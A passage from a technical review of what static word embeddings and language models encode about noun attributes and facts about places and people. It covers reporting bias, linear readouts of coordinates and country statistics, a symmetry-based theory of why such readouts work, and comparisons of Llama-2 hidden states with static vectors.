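Much of the apparent disagreement, however, comes from how the studies measured performance. Suppose a projection correlates with people's ratings at 0.47, and both follow a bell curve. Suppose also that 11% of nouns count as having the property, which is the average for the attributes that Rubinstein and colleagues tested. If a program labels the 11% of nouns with the highest projections as positive, about 32% of those labels will be correct, and precision, recall and the F-score will all be about 0.32. The classifiers of Rubinstein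 and colleagues did about as well, with an average F-score of 0.34 for attributes using word2vec vectors.

So a seemingly good median correlation and a seemingly poor F-score can come from signals of about the same strength. The calculation ignores the differences in properties, vectors and categories, but it shows that the two results are compatible. A signal of this strength can roughly order a list of animals, but a program that uses it to pick out the few words in a large vocabulary that have the attribute will make many errors.

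The projection results don't cover the attributes that were hardest for the classifiers. Projection can place words for size along a line from small to large, but there is no obvious line for *yellow* because it has no opposite. Grand and colleagues suggest that attributes with several separate values, such as colour, might need more than one dimension.

### Attributes in language models and image models

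Language models also learn from text, so they can help show whether information about attributes is missing from text altogether. Early results suggested that it might be. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) report in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* that earlier work had repeatedly found that models such as GPT-2 and RoBERTa exaggerate reporting bias. When they asked much larger models, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects, these models did significantly better and came closer to people's judgements.

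Both models are old, and there is little reason to expect current ones to do worse. They learned many typical colours from text alone, which rules out the strictest version of the reporting-bias explanation for colour. Unlike skip-gram, they could use whole passages and word order, so Liu and colleagues limit their conclusion to reporting bias that shows up in local co-occurrences.

Reading whole sentences isn't enough by itself to make an attribute easy to read out. Grand and colleagues repeated their projection test with two early language models, ELMo and BERT, and with other static vectors:

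| Source of the vectors | Type | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | static | 0.47 |
| BERT | language model | 0.42 |
| FastText | static | 0.41 |
| Word2vec | static | 0.33 |
| ELMo | language model | 0.26 |

The language models had no general advantage on this test of size, danger and similar attributes, but they might have done better if the attributes had been read out differently. When Sommerauer had language models of the same generation fill in missing words, they seemed to capture some properties, but models trained further on a reasoning task did not show this knowledge.

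People can also extract a lot from context. Paperno describes an online game in which players see sentences with a word removed and choose which of two words is missing. Players could distinguish more than 80% of the word pairs, though the sample was not representative. The exceptions included *hyena* and *jackal*, and *baseball* and *basketball*. Players bring their own knowledge of the world to the sentences, so this is a generous estimate of what a program could learn from the same text.

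If reporting bias were the main problem, models trained on images should have a large advantage on attributes. The image vectors that Collell and Moens tested in 2016 were generally better for colour and shape, but they too predicted categories better than most other properties. In 2025, Oneata and colleagues ran the same classifier test on much larger models. Image models also trained on text did slightly better than language models, and models trained only on images did about as well as language models, even on functions and general knowledge. Training on images therefore helps, but it doesn't make attributes as a whole easy to predict.

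### Which explanations survive

Correcting wrong labels in the tests raised some scores, as Herbelot and Vecchi found for animals, but wrong labels can't be the main cause of the low scores. Sommerauer and Fokkens checked their negative examples, and *red* and *yellow* still had the lowest scores. In the projection tests, people rated every item, and the projections for weight and loudness still barely predicted their ratings.

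A weaker version of the reporting bias explanation still holds. Text contains information about colours, as the results from large language models show, but the words next to a noun often don't include it. Static vectors depend on those neighbouring words, so they would carry only a weak signal. A weak signal also fits the results better than no signal, since projections often put things in roughly the right order but classifiers still make many mistakes.

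The evidence that readouts work less well for dissimilar things is at least as good. Sommerauer and Fokkens, and Oneata and colleagues in a larger study, found that scores rise with the similarity of the things that share a property. The two explanations also reinforce each other, because a weak signal matters less for properties that tend to occur together.

In the model of Korchinski and colleagues, attributes with little effect on co-occurrence belong to the low-ranked patterns that short vectors lose first. Colour may be one of these attributes, but this is an inference, because none of these property tests measured which patterns contain the information about colour. One could test it by training vectors of increasing length on the same text and running the same classifiers on each set. If the inference is right, scores for categories should level off early, while scores for colours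 should keep rising with vector length, at least until the added dimensions contain mostly noise.

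## Regression from entity vectors to recorded facts about countries and cities

A latitude or a fertility rate belongs to one particular place, while being yellow or dangerous is a property of a whole kind of thing. Facts about places suit a trained readout better than most attributes of common nouns do, because their values are exact and the items are all countries or all cities, rather than things as different as lemons and taxis that share a color. Before word2vec existed, psychologists had shown that ordinary text contains some facts of this kind about places.

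### Maps from newspaper text

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested whether cities that are close together on the map also occur in similar contexts. They used 50 large American cities and samples from three newspapers of the mid-1990s, with three to five million words each. For each newspaper, they used latent semantic analysis (LSA) to compress a table of words and paragraphs into 300 numbers per word, and calculated the cosine for every pair of cities. They then applied multidimensional scaling, which arranges items on a flat sheet so that similar items lie close together. No step used the true locations. Only afterwards did they compare the two axes of the sheet with longitude and latitude:

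| Source of the map | Correlation with longitude | Correlation with latitude |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| City names within five words of each other, in a trillion words | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Average of 28 students' maps | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The fourth row checks whether the newspaper format explains the result. Articles often open with a city and its state, so *Memphis* and *Nashville* might have similar vectors only because *Tennessee* follows both. Counting how often two city names occur together avoids this problem, and it gave about the same correlations. But it needed roughly 250,000 times as much text as comparing contexts did.

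These maps are rough and show only relative positions. Turning a map upside down does not change its distances, so the method cannot distinguish north from south. The similarity between neighbouring cities can also be weak. None of the 50 words nearest to *Seattle* was among the nearest neighbours of *Portland*, which suggests that the two names share few contexts.

Louwerse and Zwaan estimated population more simply, by counting how often each newspaper mentioned a city. The counts correlated with population at 0.85, 0.84 and 0.61, compared with 0.51 for the students' estimates. New York probably accounts for much of the correlation, since it had about twice as many people as any other city and, in the *Wall Street Journal*, twice as many mentions. The match is looser among smaller cities. The *Journal* mentioned Boston almost five times as often as San Antonio, which had 60% more people.

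### Predicting a whole database entry

Gupta and colleagues trained readouts on known facts, which gives absolute values instead of a relative map, and they tried to predict nearly everything that the FreeBase database recorded about a place. Their skip-gram vectors came from 100 billion words of news and had 1,000 numbers for each named entity. The data were:

| | Countries | Cities |
|---|---|---|
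| Entities | 260 | 1,645 |
| Numeric attributes | 707 | 211 |
| Yes-or-no attributes | 247 | 106 |

Many of the numeric attributes are the same quantity in different years, such as 52 years of fertility rates, so these are not 707 independent tests. Gupta and colleagues left out any attribute with fewer than 15 recorded values and rescaled the numeric ones from 0 to 1.

They trained a separate logistic regression for each attribute. The output is the probability of yes for a yes-or-no fact, such as World Bank membership, and the predicted value on the 0-to-1 scale for a quantity. They trained on 60% of the places, used 20% to choose settings, and tested on the remaining 20%, about 52 countries and 329 cities.

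For the numeric attributes, the error is the number of positions by which a prediction shifts a place in the ranking. Suppose the list is Germany with 80 million people, Spain with 36 million and the Netherlands with 17 million. If the model predicts 56 million for Spain, Spain is still second, so the error is 0. If it predicts 16 million, Spain drops to third, and the error is 1. The median error over the test places is computed for each attribute and divided by the length of the full list. The normalized rank score is the average of these results over all attributes, and it lies between 0 and 1. A score of 0.1 means predictions are typically off by a tenth of the list, or 4 positions out of 40.

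The baseline always predicts the most common answer for a yes-or-no attribute and the mean for a numeric one. For an upper bound, Gupta and colleagues trained the same kind of regression with the true attributes as input, so it only had to learn which input to copy.

| Measure | Baseline | Word vectors | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, countries (higher is better) | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
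| Accuracy, cities | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Rank score, countries (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Rank score, cities | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

For countries, the vectors made about 30% fewer errors than the baseline on yes-or-no attributes. Most of the correct answers are no, so the F-score is more informative than the error rate. It was 0.13 for the baseline, 0.51 for the vectors and 0.77 for the upper bound.

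The average rank scores are less impressive than they look, because the mean is a weak baseline for skewed quantities. A few very populous countries, for example, pull the mean population far above that of a typical country. The median is a better baseline. Half of all countries rank within a quarter of the list's length from the median, so always guessing the median would score about 0.25 on any attribute. The average score of 0.22 for countries is only slightly better than that, and the average of 0.25 for cities is no better. The evidence that vectors encode such facts therefore has to come from particular attributes.

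### Contextual support

The scores for countries vary widely between groups of attributes:

| Attribute | Word vectors | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| latitude and longitude | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| national income per head | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| carbon dioxide emissions per head | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| fertility rate | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| telephone calling code | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| life expectancy | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| total economic output (nominal GDP) | 0.22 | 0.34 |
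| population | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| numeric ISO code | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| government debt | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| date founded | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The first five are far better than a blind guess. Population scores only what one would get by always guessing the middle country, even though it compares well with its baseline.

Gupta and colleagues explain the differences mainly by contextual support, meaning how consistently and specifically the words around a place's name express the attribute. Income per head has strong support because the names of rich countries share contexts that a readout can learn. *Luxembourg*, for example, occurs near words such as *rich* and *broadband* more often than *India* does. Total output has less support because it depends on size as well as wealth. India's economy is much larger than Luxembourg's, but this affects what people write about daily life in the two countries much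 less than the difference in wealth does. Although total output can be calculated from population and output per head, vectors that encode those two attributes need not encode the total, because each attribute has to leave its own traces in the text.

The score for population was poor, even though counting mentions worked well for American cities. Part of the reason may be that word2vec approximates PMI, which divides out how frequent each word is and so removes much of the information that the counts relied on.

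The words around a country's name do not help predict its numeric ISO code. These codes are assigned roughly in alphabetical order, and Spain's is 724. Even if the training text states this code, 724 does not occur near the names of other countries, so a readout cannot generalize from it. Predictions of the codes from the vectors were slightly worse than the baseline.

Calling codes look just as arbitrary, but the vectors predicted them about as well as they predicted income, because the codes follow geography. Codes starting with 2 are mostly in Africa, those starting with 3 in southern and eastern Europe, and those starting with 4 in western and northern Europe. A readout that can locate a country can therefore predict its code, even if no text mentions the code. Similarly, a classifier can identify sweet things by identifying food. A good score shows that the vectors contain something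 that varies with the attribute, which need not be the attribute itself.

This also applies to the fertility rate. Gupta and colleagues call the information in the vectors surprisingly subtle, because fertility depends on family policy as well as wealth, and is higher in France and Finland than in Germany and Italy. But the model could have got its average score of 0.12 mostly by separating rich countries from poor ones, so the score doesn't show that it put those four countries in the right order.

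A second cause of failure is a shortage of data. FreeBase had founding dates for 61 countries and government debt for a median of only 24, which leaves about five to test on. Gupta and colleagues expected debt to have contextual support, so they attribute its poor score to the small sample. With two explanations available, any result is easy to explain after the fact. Contextual support would be a stronger explanation if someone measured it separately from the scores, as Sommerauer did by checking which neighbouring words express a property.

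The yes-or-no attributes show a similar pattern:

| Attribute | Word vectors | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| continent | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| membership of organizations | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| official language | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| currency used | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| form of government | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Some of the failures reflect flaws in the database more than in the vectors. FreeBase's forms of government included "republic", "presidential system" and "unitary state", which can all apply to the same country, but it had no category for authoritarian systems.

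### From similarity to position

Location was the best-predicted group, so Gupta and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the distance between places. One was the raw cosine between two vectors. The other was the distance between the positions that the regressions predicted. The table shows how each correlated with true distances in the test sets:

| | Countries | Cities |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | −0.36 | −0.45 |
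| Distance between predicted positions | 0.49 | 0.88 |

The correlations in the first row are negative because places with similar vectors tend to be close together. For cities, training a readout raised the size of the correlation from 0.45 to 0.88. Both rows use the same vectors, so the vectors already contained the information about location, but the cosine obscured it. A cosine uses all 1,000 numbers, including those that reflect a city's language, industries or football clubs. A regression can give little weight to the numbers that don't help with location. The correlation for countries improved much less, possibly because there were only about 156 countries to train on, compared with 987 cities.

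The errors in the raw cosines reflect culture. German cities were too close to each other and too far from Spanish ones, and Mexican cities were much too close to Spanish ones. Regression removed the errors for German cities and reduced the error for Mexican cities. It still misplaced some countries. The regressions moved Panama, El Salvador and Nicaragua towards South America, and put Nauru and French Polynesia, which are in the Pacific, in the Indian Ocean near Mauritius and the Seychelles.

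### Errors in kilometres

In *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between each city's predicted and actual location, which a correlation does not show. They used 440 cities with one-word names, 124 for training and 316 for testing.

They did not predict latitude and longitude. Longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the middle of the Pacific, so two neighbouring islands can have very different values. Instead, they described each city as a point on the surface of a ball, with three coordinates and length 1, and trained a linear map from the word vector to those three numbers. The map, a matrix *T*, minimizes

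$$\lVert XT-Y\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert T\rVert^2$$

where the rows of *X* are the word vectors and the rows of *Y* are the true positions. The second term penalizes large weights. It is necessary because the map has 900 weights for vectors of 300 numbers, and there are only 124 training cities. After scaling each predicted point *w* to length 1, the distance to the true point *y* along the Earth's surface, in kilometres, is

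$$g=6371\arccos(w\cdot y)$$

Some of the results were:

| Vectors | Mean error (km) | Median error (km) | Ten nearest cities correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 10,007 | 10,007 | 3% |
| Skip-gram, grammatical contexts | 3,240 | 2,464 | 18% |
| GloVe, 6 billion words | 2,604 | 2,116 | 22% |
| Skip-gram, two words on each side | 2,279 | 1,762 | 28% |
| Skip-gram, five words on each side | 1,985 | 1,642 | 27% |
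| FastText | 1,686 | 1,429 | 34% |
| LSA | 1,437 | 1,159 | 42% |

The last column compares the ten nearest cities on the predicted map with the ten nearest on the real one.

The best mean error is about the distance from London to Rome, which is much better than chance but wider than most European countries. Even a low mean error would not show whether the vectors can place a city within its country or only identify the country. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) measures this as part of a comparison with language models.

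LSA did best, although it is older and simpler than the other methods. This surprised Konkol and colleagues, but it fits what is known about context windows. LSA counts which words occur in the same document, and such wide contexts tend to group words by topic, whereas narrow ones group them by the kind of thing they name. Cities are all the same kind of thing, so a model has to distinguish them by what people discuss alongside them. Skip-gram also did better with wider contexts, and its mean error fell from 3,240 km with grammatical contexts to 1,985 km with the widest window. The other sets of vectors differ in training text as well as method, so comparisons among them are less reliable.

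The mean error also depended on vector length. With GloVe, it fell from 3,776 km with 50 numbers per word to 2,604 km with 300. With LSA, it fell steeply up to 300 numbers, fell slightly more up to 600, and then levelled off. Some of the location information must therefore be in fairly weak patterns that short vectors leave out.

With most of the vectors, around 90% of the predicted city locations were within 2,500 km of the true ones, and a few were very far off. Predictions were no worse for rare names than for common ones. When Konkol and colleagues checked the extreme errors by hand, the main problem was names shared with something more famous. *Kobe* is also the basketball player Kobe Bryant, *Bismarck* is a German chancellor, and several cities are called *Midland*. A static vector averages over everything a name refers to, so a large error can occur even when the vectors contain information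 about the city.

### Facts that name another entity

Some facts, such as Nepal's capital, have another entity as their value. In *Distributed Prediction of Relations for Entities*, Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2017) tried to predict the vector of that second entity for about 400 relations from seven parts of FreeBase, including countries, people, books and animals. They compared two methods. The first adds the average offset of the training pairs to the first entity's vector, much like 3CosAvg in the analogy tests. The second is a small neural network that takes the first entity's vector and a label for the relation, and can vary the offset from one entity to another.

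They scored each answer by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right entity is the nearest to the predicted vector, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. The average over all relations was 0.14 for the offset and 0.22 for the network, compared with 0.06 for a baseline that ranks the training answers by frequency. A score of 0.22 could mean that the right answer is usually fourth or fifth, or that it is first about a fifth of the time and far down the list otherwise. These are some of the answers that came first:

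| Question | Correct | Average offset | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's continent | *Asia* | *Japan* | *Asia* |
| Nepal's capital | *Kathmandu* | *Nepal* | *Dhaka* |
| Qatar's capital | *Doha* | *Qatar* | *Riyadh* |
| Venezuela's capital | *Caracas* | *Caracas* | *Quito* |

The offset often gave the country itself, as 3CosAdd does when it is allowed to return a word from the question. The network nearly always gave the right kind of answer but often picked a neighbouring country's capital. On continents, the network scored 0.77, while the offset scored 0.29, which was no better than the baseline. The offset's low score is expected because many countries share a continent, and a constant offset fits such many-to-one relations poorly.

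Even the network scored below 0.1 on 45% of the relations and above 0.3 on only 25%. More training data did not reliably help, and for countries, relations with more examples tended to have lower scores. Gupta, Boleda and Padó identify two causes. One is that many relations have several right answers. If the training data link the United States to all of its states, the network learns to predict something like their average, which may not be close to any one state. In all seven parts of the database, the network tended to do worse on relations with more answers per entity.

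The other cause is again a lack of contextual support. A country usually has only one or two former currencies. Text may mention them often, but in phrases such as "used to pay with". Skip-gram ignores the order of words in a window, so it loses the structure that distinguishes a former currency from a current one. These relations scored poorly even though their answers were almost unambiguous. Relations with both ambiguous answers and little contextual support were essentially impossible to predict.

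### Why a weighted sum can recover a coordinate

Contextual support explains why information about location gets into the vectors, but not why a linear readout can extract it. Distance along a map is a continuous quantity, and nothing in the training of word2vec requires the vectors to change steadily from west to east. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada and colleagues derive this from one assumption about text. For a group of words with positions in time or space, they assume that

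$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\,F(\text{distance between }i\text{ and }j)$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur together, $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities, and *F* is some function. How much more often two words co-occur than chance predicts then depends only on how far apart they are. This is translation symmetry, because moving both words by the same amount leaves that ratio unchanged. For instance, January and February should exceed chance by the same factor as November and December.

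As in the theory of analogies, the vectors come from the strongest eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table. With translation symmetry, these eigenvectors are waves. The months show why. Number them from 0 to 11, and let *C*(*d*) be the table's entry for two months that are *d* months apart. Now give month *m* the value cos(2π*m*/12), which rises and falls once a year. Multiplying the table by this wave gives, for month *m*,

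$$\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi(m+d)}{12}=\Big[\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi d}{12}\Big]\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12}$$

The step uses the formula for the cosine of a sum. Its sine terms cancel because *C* is the same for *d* months later and *d* months earlier. The result is the original cosine wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue, so each month gets one coordinate from a cosine and one from a sine. These coordinates place the months on a circle in calendar order, 30 degrees apart.

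The other eigenvectors are waves that complete two or more cycles a year. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, the slow waves have the largest eigenvalues, so even vectors with few dimensions retain them.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked the months on a small, 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. Replacing each entry for two months with the average for all pairs the same number of months apart accounted for 87% of the variation in the table. In the plane of the slowest wave, the median angle between neighbouring months was 31 degrees. May needs special treatment in such tests because *may* is also a common verb.

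### Adding waves to get a position

A circle has no ends, but a road or a series of historical years does. The eigenvectors are still waves there, with slightly different lengths. Suppose towns are spread along a road from *x* = −1 to *x* = 1, and co-occurrence falls off slowly with distance. The slowest waves are then close to

$$\sin\frac{\pi x}{2},\qquad \cos\pi x,\qquad \sin\frac{3\pi x}{2}$$

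The first rises steadily from one end of the road to the other, so it is almost a measure of position already. The second has the same value at both ends and can't tell left from right. The third corrects the first. A linear readout only has to choose weights, and the best ones for towns spread evenly along the road are about 0.81, 0 and −0.09:

| True position | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
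| First wave only | −0.81 | −0.57 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| First and third waves | −0.90 | −0.51 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

The first wave alone leaves 1.4% of the variation in position unexplained, and the two together leave 0.2%. Most of the remaining error is at the ends, where the readout gives positions too close to the middle.

Karkada and colleagues prove a more general bound for positions that wrap around, as the months do. With *r* components and a position in *D* dimensions, the squared error of the best linear readout shrinks at least as fast as $r^{-1/D}$ when *r* is large. Halving this bound requires twice as many components for a date (*D* = 1) and four times as many for a place on a map (*D* = 2).

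A test of the readout used vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. Each of 100 trials fitted a linear regression to 60 years and predicted the others. The error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate as components were added. Without a penalty on large weights, the error on the other years peaked sharply when the number of components reached 60, because the regression could then fit all the training years exactly. A suitable penalty removed this peak. The years of the two world wars deviated slightly from the pattern, since Wikipedia has very many articles about those wars.

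For places, the evidence is more approximate. Karkada and colleagues compared the strongest patterns in the vectors for 48 American states with those in a table built only from the distances between the states. The two sets of patterns looked alike, and both varied slowly across the map. However, the exact formulas do not apply because the states are unevenly spaced, and the researchers compared the patterns only by eye.

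### Months without month pairs

If the circle of months came only from how often months occur together, erasing those co-occurrences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they actually edited the co-occurrence table, setting the entry for every pair of months to the level expected by chance. This is a cleaner test, because deleting sentences would also remove some of the months' co-occurrences with other words.

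With vectors of 1,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the values that the researchers had erased. *Ski* occurs more often near *December* than near *August*, and *beach* occurs more often near *August*, so the months' co-occurrences with other words contain enough information to put them in order. Analogies survive a similar deletion of matched word pairs for much the same reason.

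To make this precise, suppose each seasonal word *i* has a favourite time of year $t_i$, and its probability at time *t* is

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,[1+g(t-t_i)]$$

where *g* is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. If two words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

$$P(i,j)=P(i)P(j)\,[1+K(t_i-t_j)]$$

where *K* depends only on the time between the two words' favourite seasons. Translation symmetry therefore need not be an assumption about months in particular. It follows from many words varying with the same hidden quantity. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, whereas the erased block always has 12 rows and 12 columns. Its entries lie between −2 and 2, so erasing it can't shift any eigenvalue by more than 24, however large the vocabulary is.

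Karkada and colleagues checked that the seasonal words were responsible by building a much smaller table from the 12 months and 10 highly seasonal words, again with the month pairs erased. They recovered the order of the months from this table, but not when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from *one* to *seventeen*. The circle became more accurate as they added more seasonal words.

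We can use these results to define contextual support more exactly. An attribute is easy to read out when many words vary with it, because it then produces a strong pattern across the whole table. Latitude, wealth and season all affect many words, from crops and weather to sports, while an ISO code affects almost none.

### From a line to a globe

Storan and colleagues extend the theory to the surface of a ball, where co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two points. The waves on a ball are called spherical harmonics, and the three slowest are the three coordinates of the point. If the symmetry held exactly for cities, the linear map that Konkol and colleagues used would need only these three waves to recover the coordinates without error. Longitude, by contrast, has a jump, so no small number of smooth waves can reproduce it exactly.

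Storan and colleagues tested the ball on stars and other objects in the night sky, using four old astronomy books totaling 131,000 words. The median cosine between an object's position in the vectors and its true position was 0.68, an error of about 47 degrees. The map is coarse, but they calculate that even perfectly symmetric statistics would give similar errors with so little text.

Cities fit the assumption less well. In the raw vectors, German cities cluster together and Mexican cities lie near Spanish ones, so borders and languages, as well as distance, affect co-occurrence. Even if only a city's country affected its vector, a readout could learn where each country is from the training cities and place new cities roughly in the right area. This was not possible in the test on countries, because Gupta and colleagues held out each test country completely. They still predicted latitude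 and longitude to within about 7% of the ranking. The readout has to place an unfamiliar country using what that country's vector shares with the vectors of others in the region.

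## Comparing static vectors with language models: what decoding shows and what intervention adds

Regression recovers a place's rough location from its static vector, and recovers it much more precisely from a language model's internal vectors. The model may have learned a different kind of information, or only more of the same kind. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, argued that language models learn some basic ingredients of a world model, and not just "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". Static vectors contain only such statistics, so they offer a direct test of this argument.

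### A map inside Llama-2

Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023, is a transformer, like most current language models. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with a fixed vector for each. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, and the updated vectors are called hidden states. Each layer can use the vectors of earlier tokens, so by the middle layers the hidden state at the last token of *Lake of the Ozarks* can contain information about the whole name.

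Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through three sizes of Llama-2, along with smaller sets such as artworks and news headlines. They then trained linear regressions on the hidden states to predict latitude and longitude, or the year of death. They scored the predictions for held-out names with

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{squared error of the predictions}}{\text{squared error of always predicting the mean}}$$

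R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the mean, and negative for worse ones. For coordinates, R² was 0.88 with the smallest Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) and 0.91 with the largest (70 billion). For year of death, it was 0.79 and 0.84, respectively. A small neural network did hardly better than the linear readout, which is the reason given for calling the representations linear. For places within New York City, the linear readout reached only 0.36 even with the largest model.

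Earlier language models had done less well. Barenholtz recounts that Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), found BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 no better than word2vec at predicting the coordinates of cities. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute this to the models' small size, since the largest had only 345 million parameters.

They also raised an objection to their own result. If the hidden states contained only a yes-or-no feature for each country, the readout could still learn where each country is, as it could with static vectors, and those locations would then be stored in the readout rather than in the model.

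Gurnee and Tegmark checked this by leaving out one whole country at a time. They measured the error for each place as the share of all places that the readout put closer to the true location than it put the place itself, which would be 0.5 by chance. With the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the readout was trained without places from that country. The predictions tended to lie in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, because the model could also have yes-or-no features for regions that cross borders.

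### The same readout on static vectors

Barenholtz took the same places, the same figures and the same division into training and test items, and changed only the vectors. There were three kinds:

- **Averaged word vectors.** The vector for *Caspian Sea* is the average of the static vectors for *Caspian* and *Sea*.
- **Static entity vectors.** A tool called Wikipedia2Vec learns one vector for each Wikipedia article, from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The city of Kobe and the basketball player Kobe Bryant therefore have separate vectors.
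- **Hidden states.** These came from Llama-2-7B and from Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model.

Averaged word vectors reached an R² between 0.50 and 0.59 for coordinates, depending on the set of vectors, and between 0.42 and 0.57 for year of death. The next table covers only the test items that have an entity vector, 5,984 places and 4,707 figures, which are somewhat easier for every method:

| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
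|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec entities | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

Replacing averaged word vectors with entity vectors, trained on the same text with the same method, raises R² by 0.13 to 0.18. A good part of the language models' advantage over word vectors could therefore come from working out which place or person a name refers to. The comparison favours the entity vectors because Barenholtz supplied each entity's identity, whereas Llama-2 had to infer it from the name. The entity vectors also come from Wikipedia, which is the source of the datasets.

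The entity vectors match Pythia's R² on coordinates, but their median error is twice as large. This can happen because R² depends on squared errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong continent lower it more than many predicted a few hundred kilometres off. Pythia presumably places most names fairly well and a few very badly. Both language models are clearly more precise on a typical place than any of the static vectors in the table.

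This precision comes from the language models' layers, not their initial vectors. When Barenholtz averaged Llama-2's initial vectors over all the tokens in a name, R² was 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as for static word vectors.

To see what a readout could use in the static vectors, Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to place names rises or falls with longitude. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as *learnt* and *organising*, while names of western places are closer to *ucla* and *purdue*, two American universities. None of these words specifies a location, yet similarity to some of them correlates with a coordinate at up to 0.45. Gupta and colleagues proposed this kind of contextual support for countries, and Karkada and colleagues' translation-symmetry theory explains why a weighted sum can turn it into a position.

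### Sorting by country and ordering within it

A high R² on a world map can come almost entirely from identifying the country. Suppose one country has towns at latitudes 9 and 11, and another has towns at 49 and 51. A readout that predicts 10 for both towns in the first country and 50 for both in the second has a total squared error of 4. Always predicting the mean latitude, 30, gives a total squared error of 1,604. The readout's R² is therefore 0.998, even though its predictions don't show which town in each country is further north.

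The real data behave similarly. Barenholtz calculated that assigning each place the average position of its true country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2's scores. For historical figures, assigning each person the average year for the correct century gives an R² that rounds to 1.00, because the dates span nearly 2,800 years.

Barenholtz therefore also measured how well each readout orders places within their own country. For latitude, the correlation was 0.36 for Llama-2, 0.25 for the entity vectors, 0.21 for Pythia and 0.07 for GloVe. For people's year of death within a century, no method's correlation exceeded 0.14. Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage lies mostly in putting places in the right country and people in the right century, which richer word associations would also be expected to improve.

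In a further experiment, more favorable to Llama-2, Barenholtz subtracted from the hidden states everything that a linear map could predict from a place's country. R² for coordinates then fell to almost zero, as expected. But a new readout trained on the remainder ordered places within countries better than the original one, with a correlation of 0.55 instead of 0.35 for latitude and 0.53 instead of 0.23 for longitude. The original readout needed weights that separate countries, which are not the best weights for separating places within a country. Also removing what static vectors could predict lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 thus encodes a fair amount of local geography, most of which is not linearly predictable from the static vectors.

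### Leaving out whole continents

A readout tested on random places has already been trained on their neighbours, so in the hardest test Barenholtz trained it on four continents and tested it on the fifth, for each continent in turn. Every kind of vector did worse than guessing the mean. R² for latitude and longitude over all the held-out places was −0.22 and −0.64 with Llama-2, −0.03 and −0.68 with the entity vectors, and −0.52 and −0.89 with GloVe. In a similar test on five blocks of death years, the language models did slightly better, with R² of 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, while all the static vectors tested stayed below zero.

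The failure on longitude is weaker evidence against an internal map than it seems. Even if a model stored the exact three-dimensional position of every place on the globe, the best linear readout trained only on places spread evenly along the equator from 20° west to 150° east would put a place at 90° west at about 35° east. That is an error of 125 degrees, and it arises because longitude is not a linear function of position on a ball. Llama-2's median longitude error for the Americas was 153 degrees. Latitude has no jump like the one in longitude at 180°, so the failure on latitude is harder to reconcile with an internal map.

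Barenholtz concludes only that accurate decoding and success on held-out names do not by themselves distinguish a representation of the world from word associations. The results don't show that language models lack internal models of the world. Llama-2-7B, the largest model in the comparison, is far smaller than the best current ones, which might do better on the held-out continents. Averaging word vectors ignores word order, so the static scores are a lower limit on what word associations can do.

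The same comparison on published "pain" and "emotion" directions gave similar results. Averaged word vectors separated sentences about pain from matched controls fairly well, though less well than language models did. The averaged vectors also distinguished twelve emotions in stories written without the emotion words.

### Control tasks, and information that a model does not use

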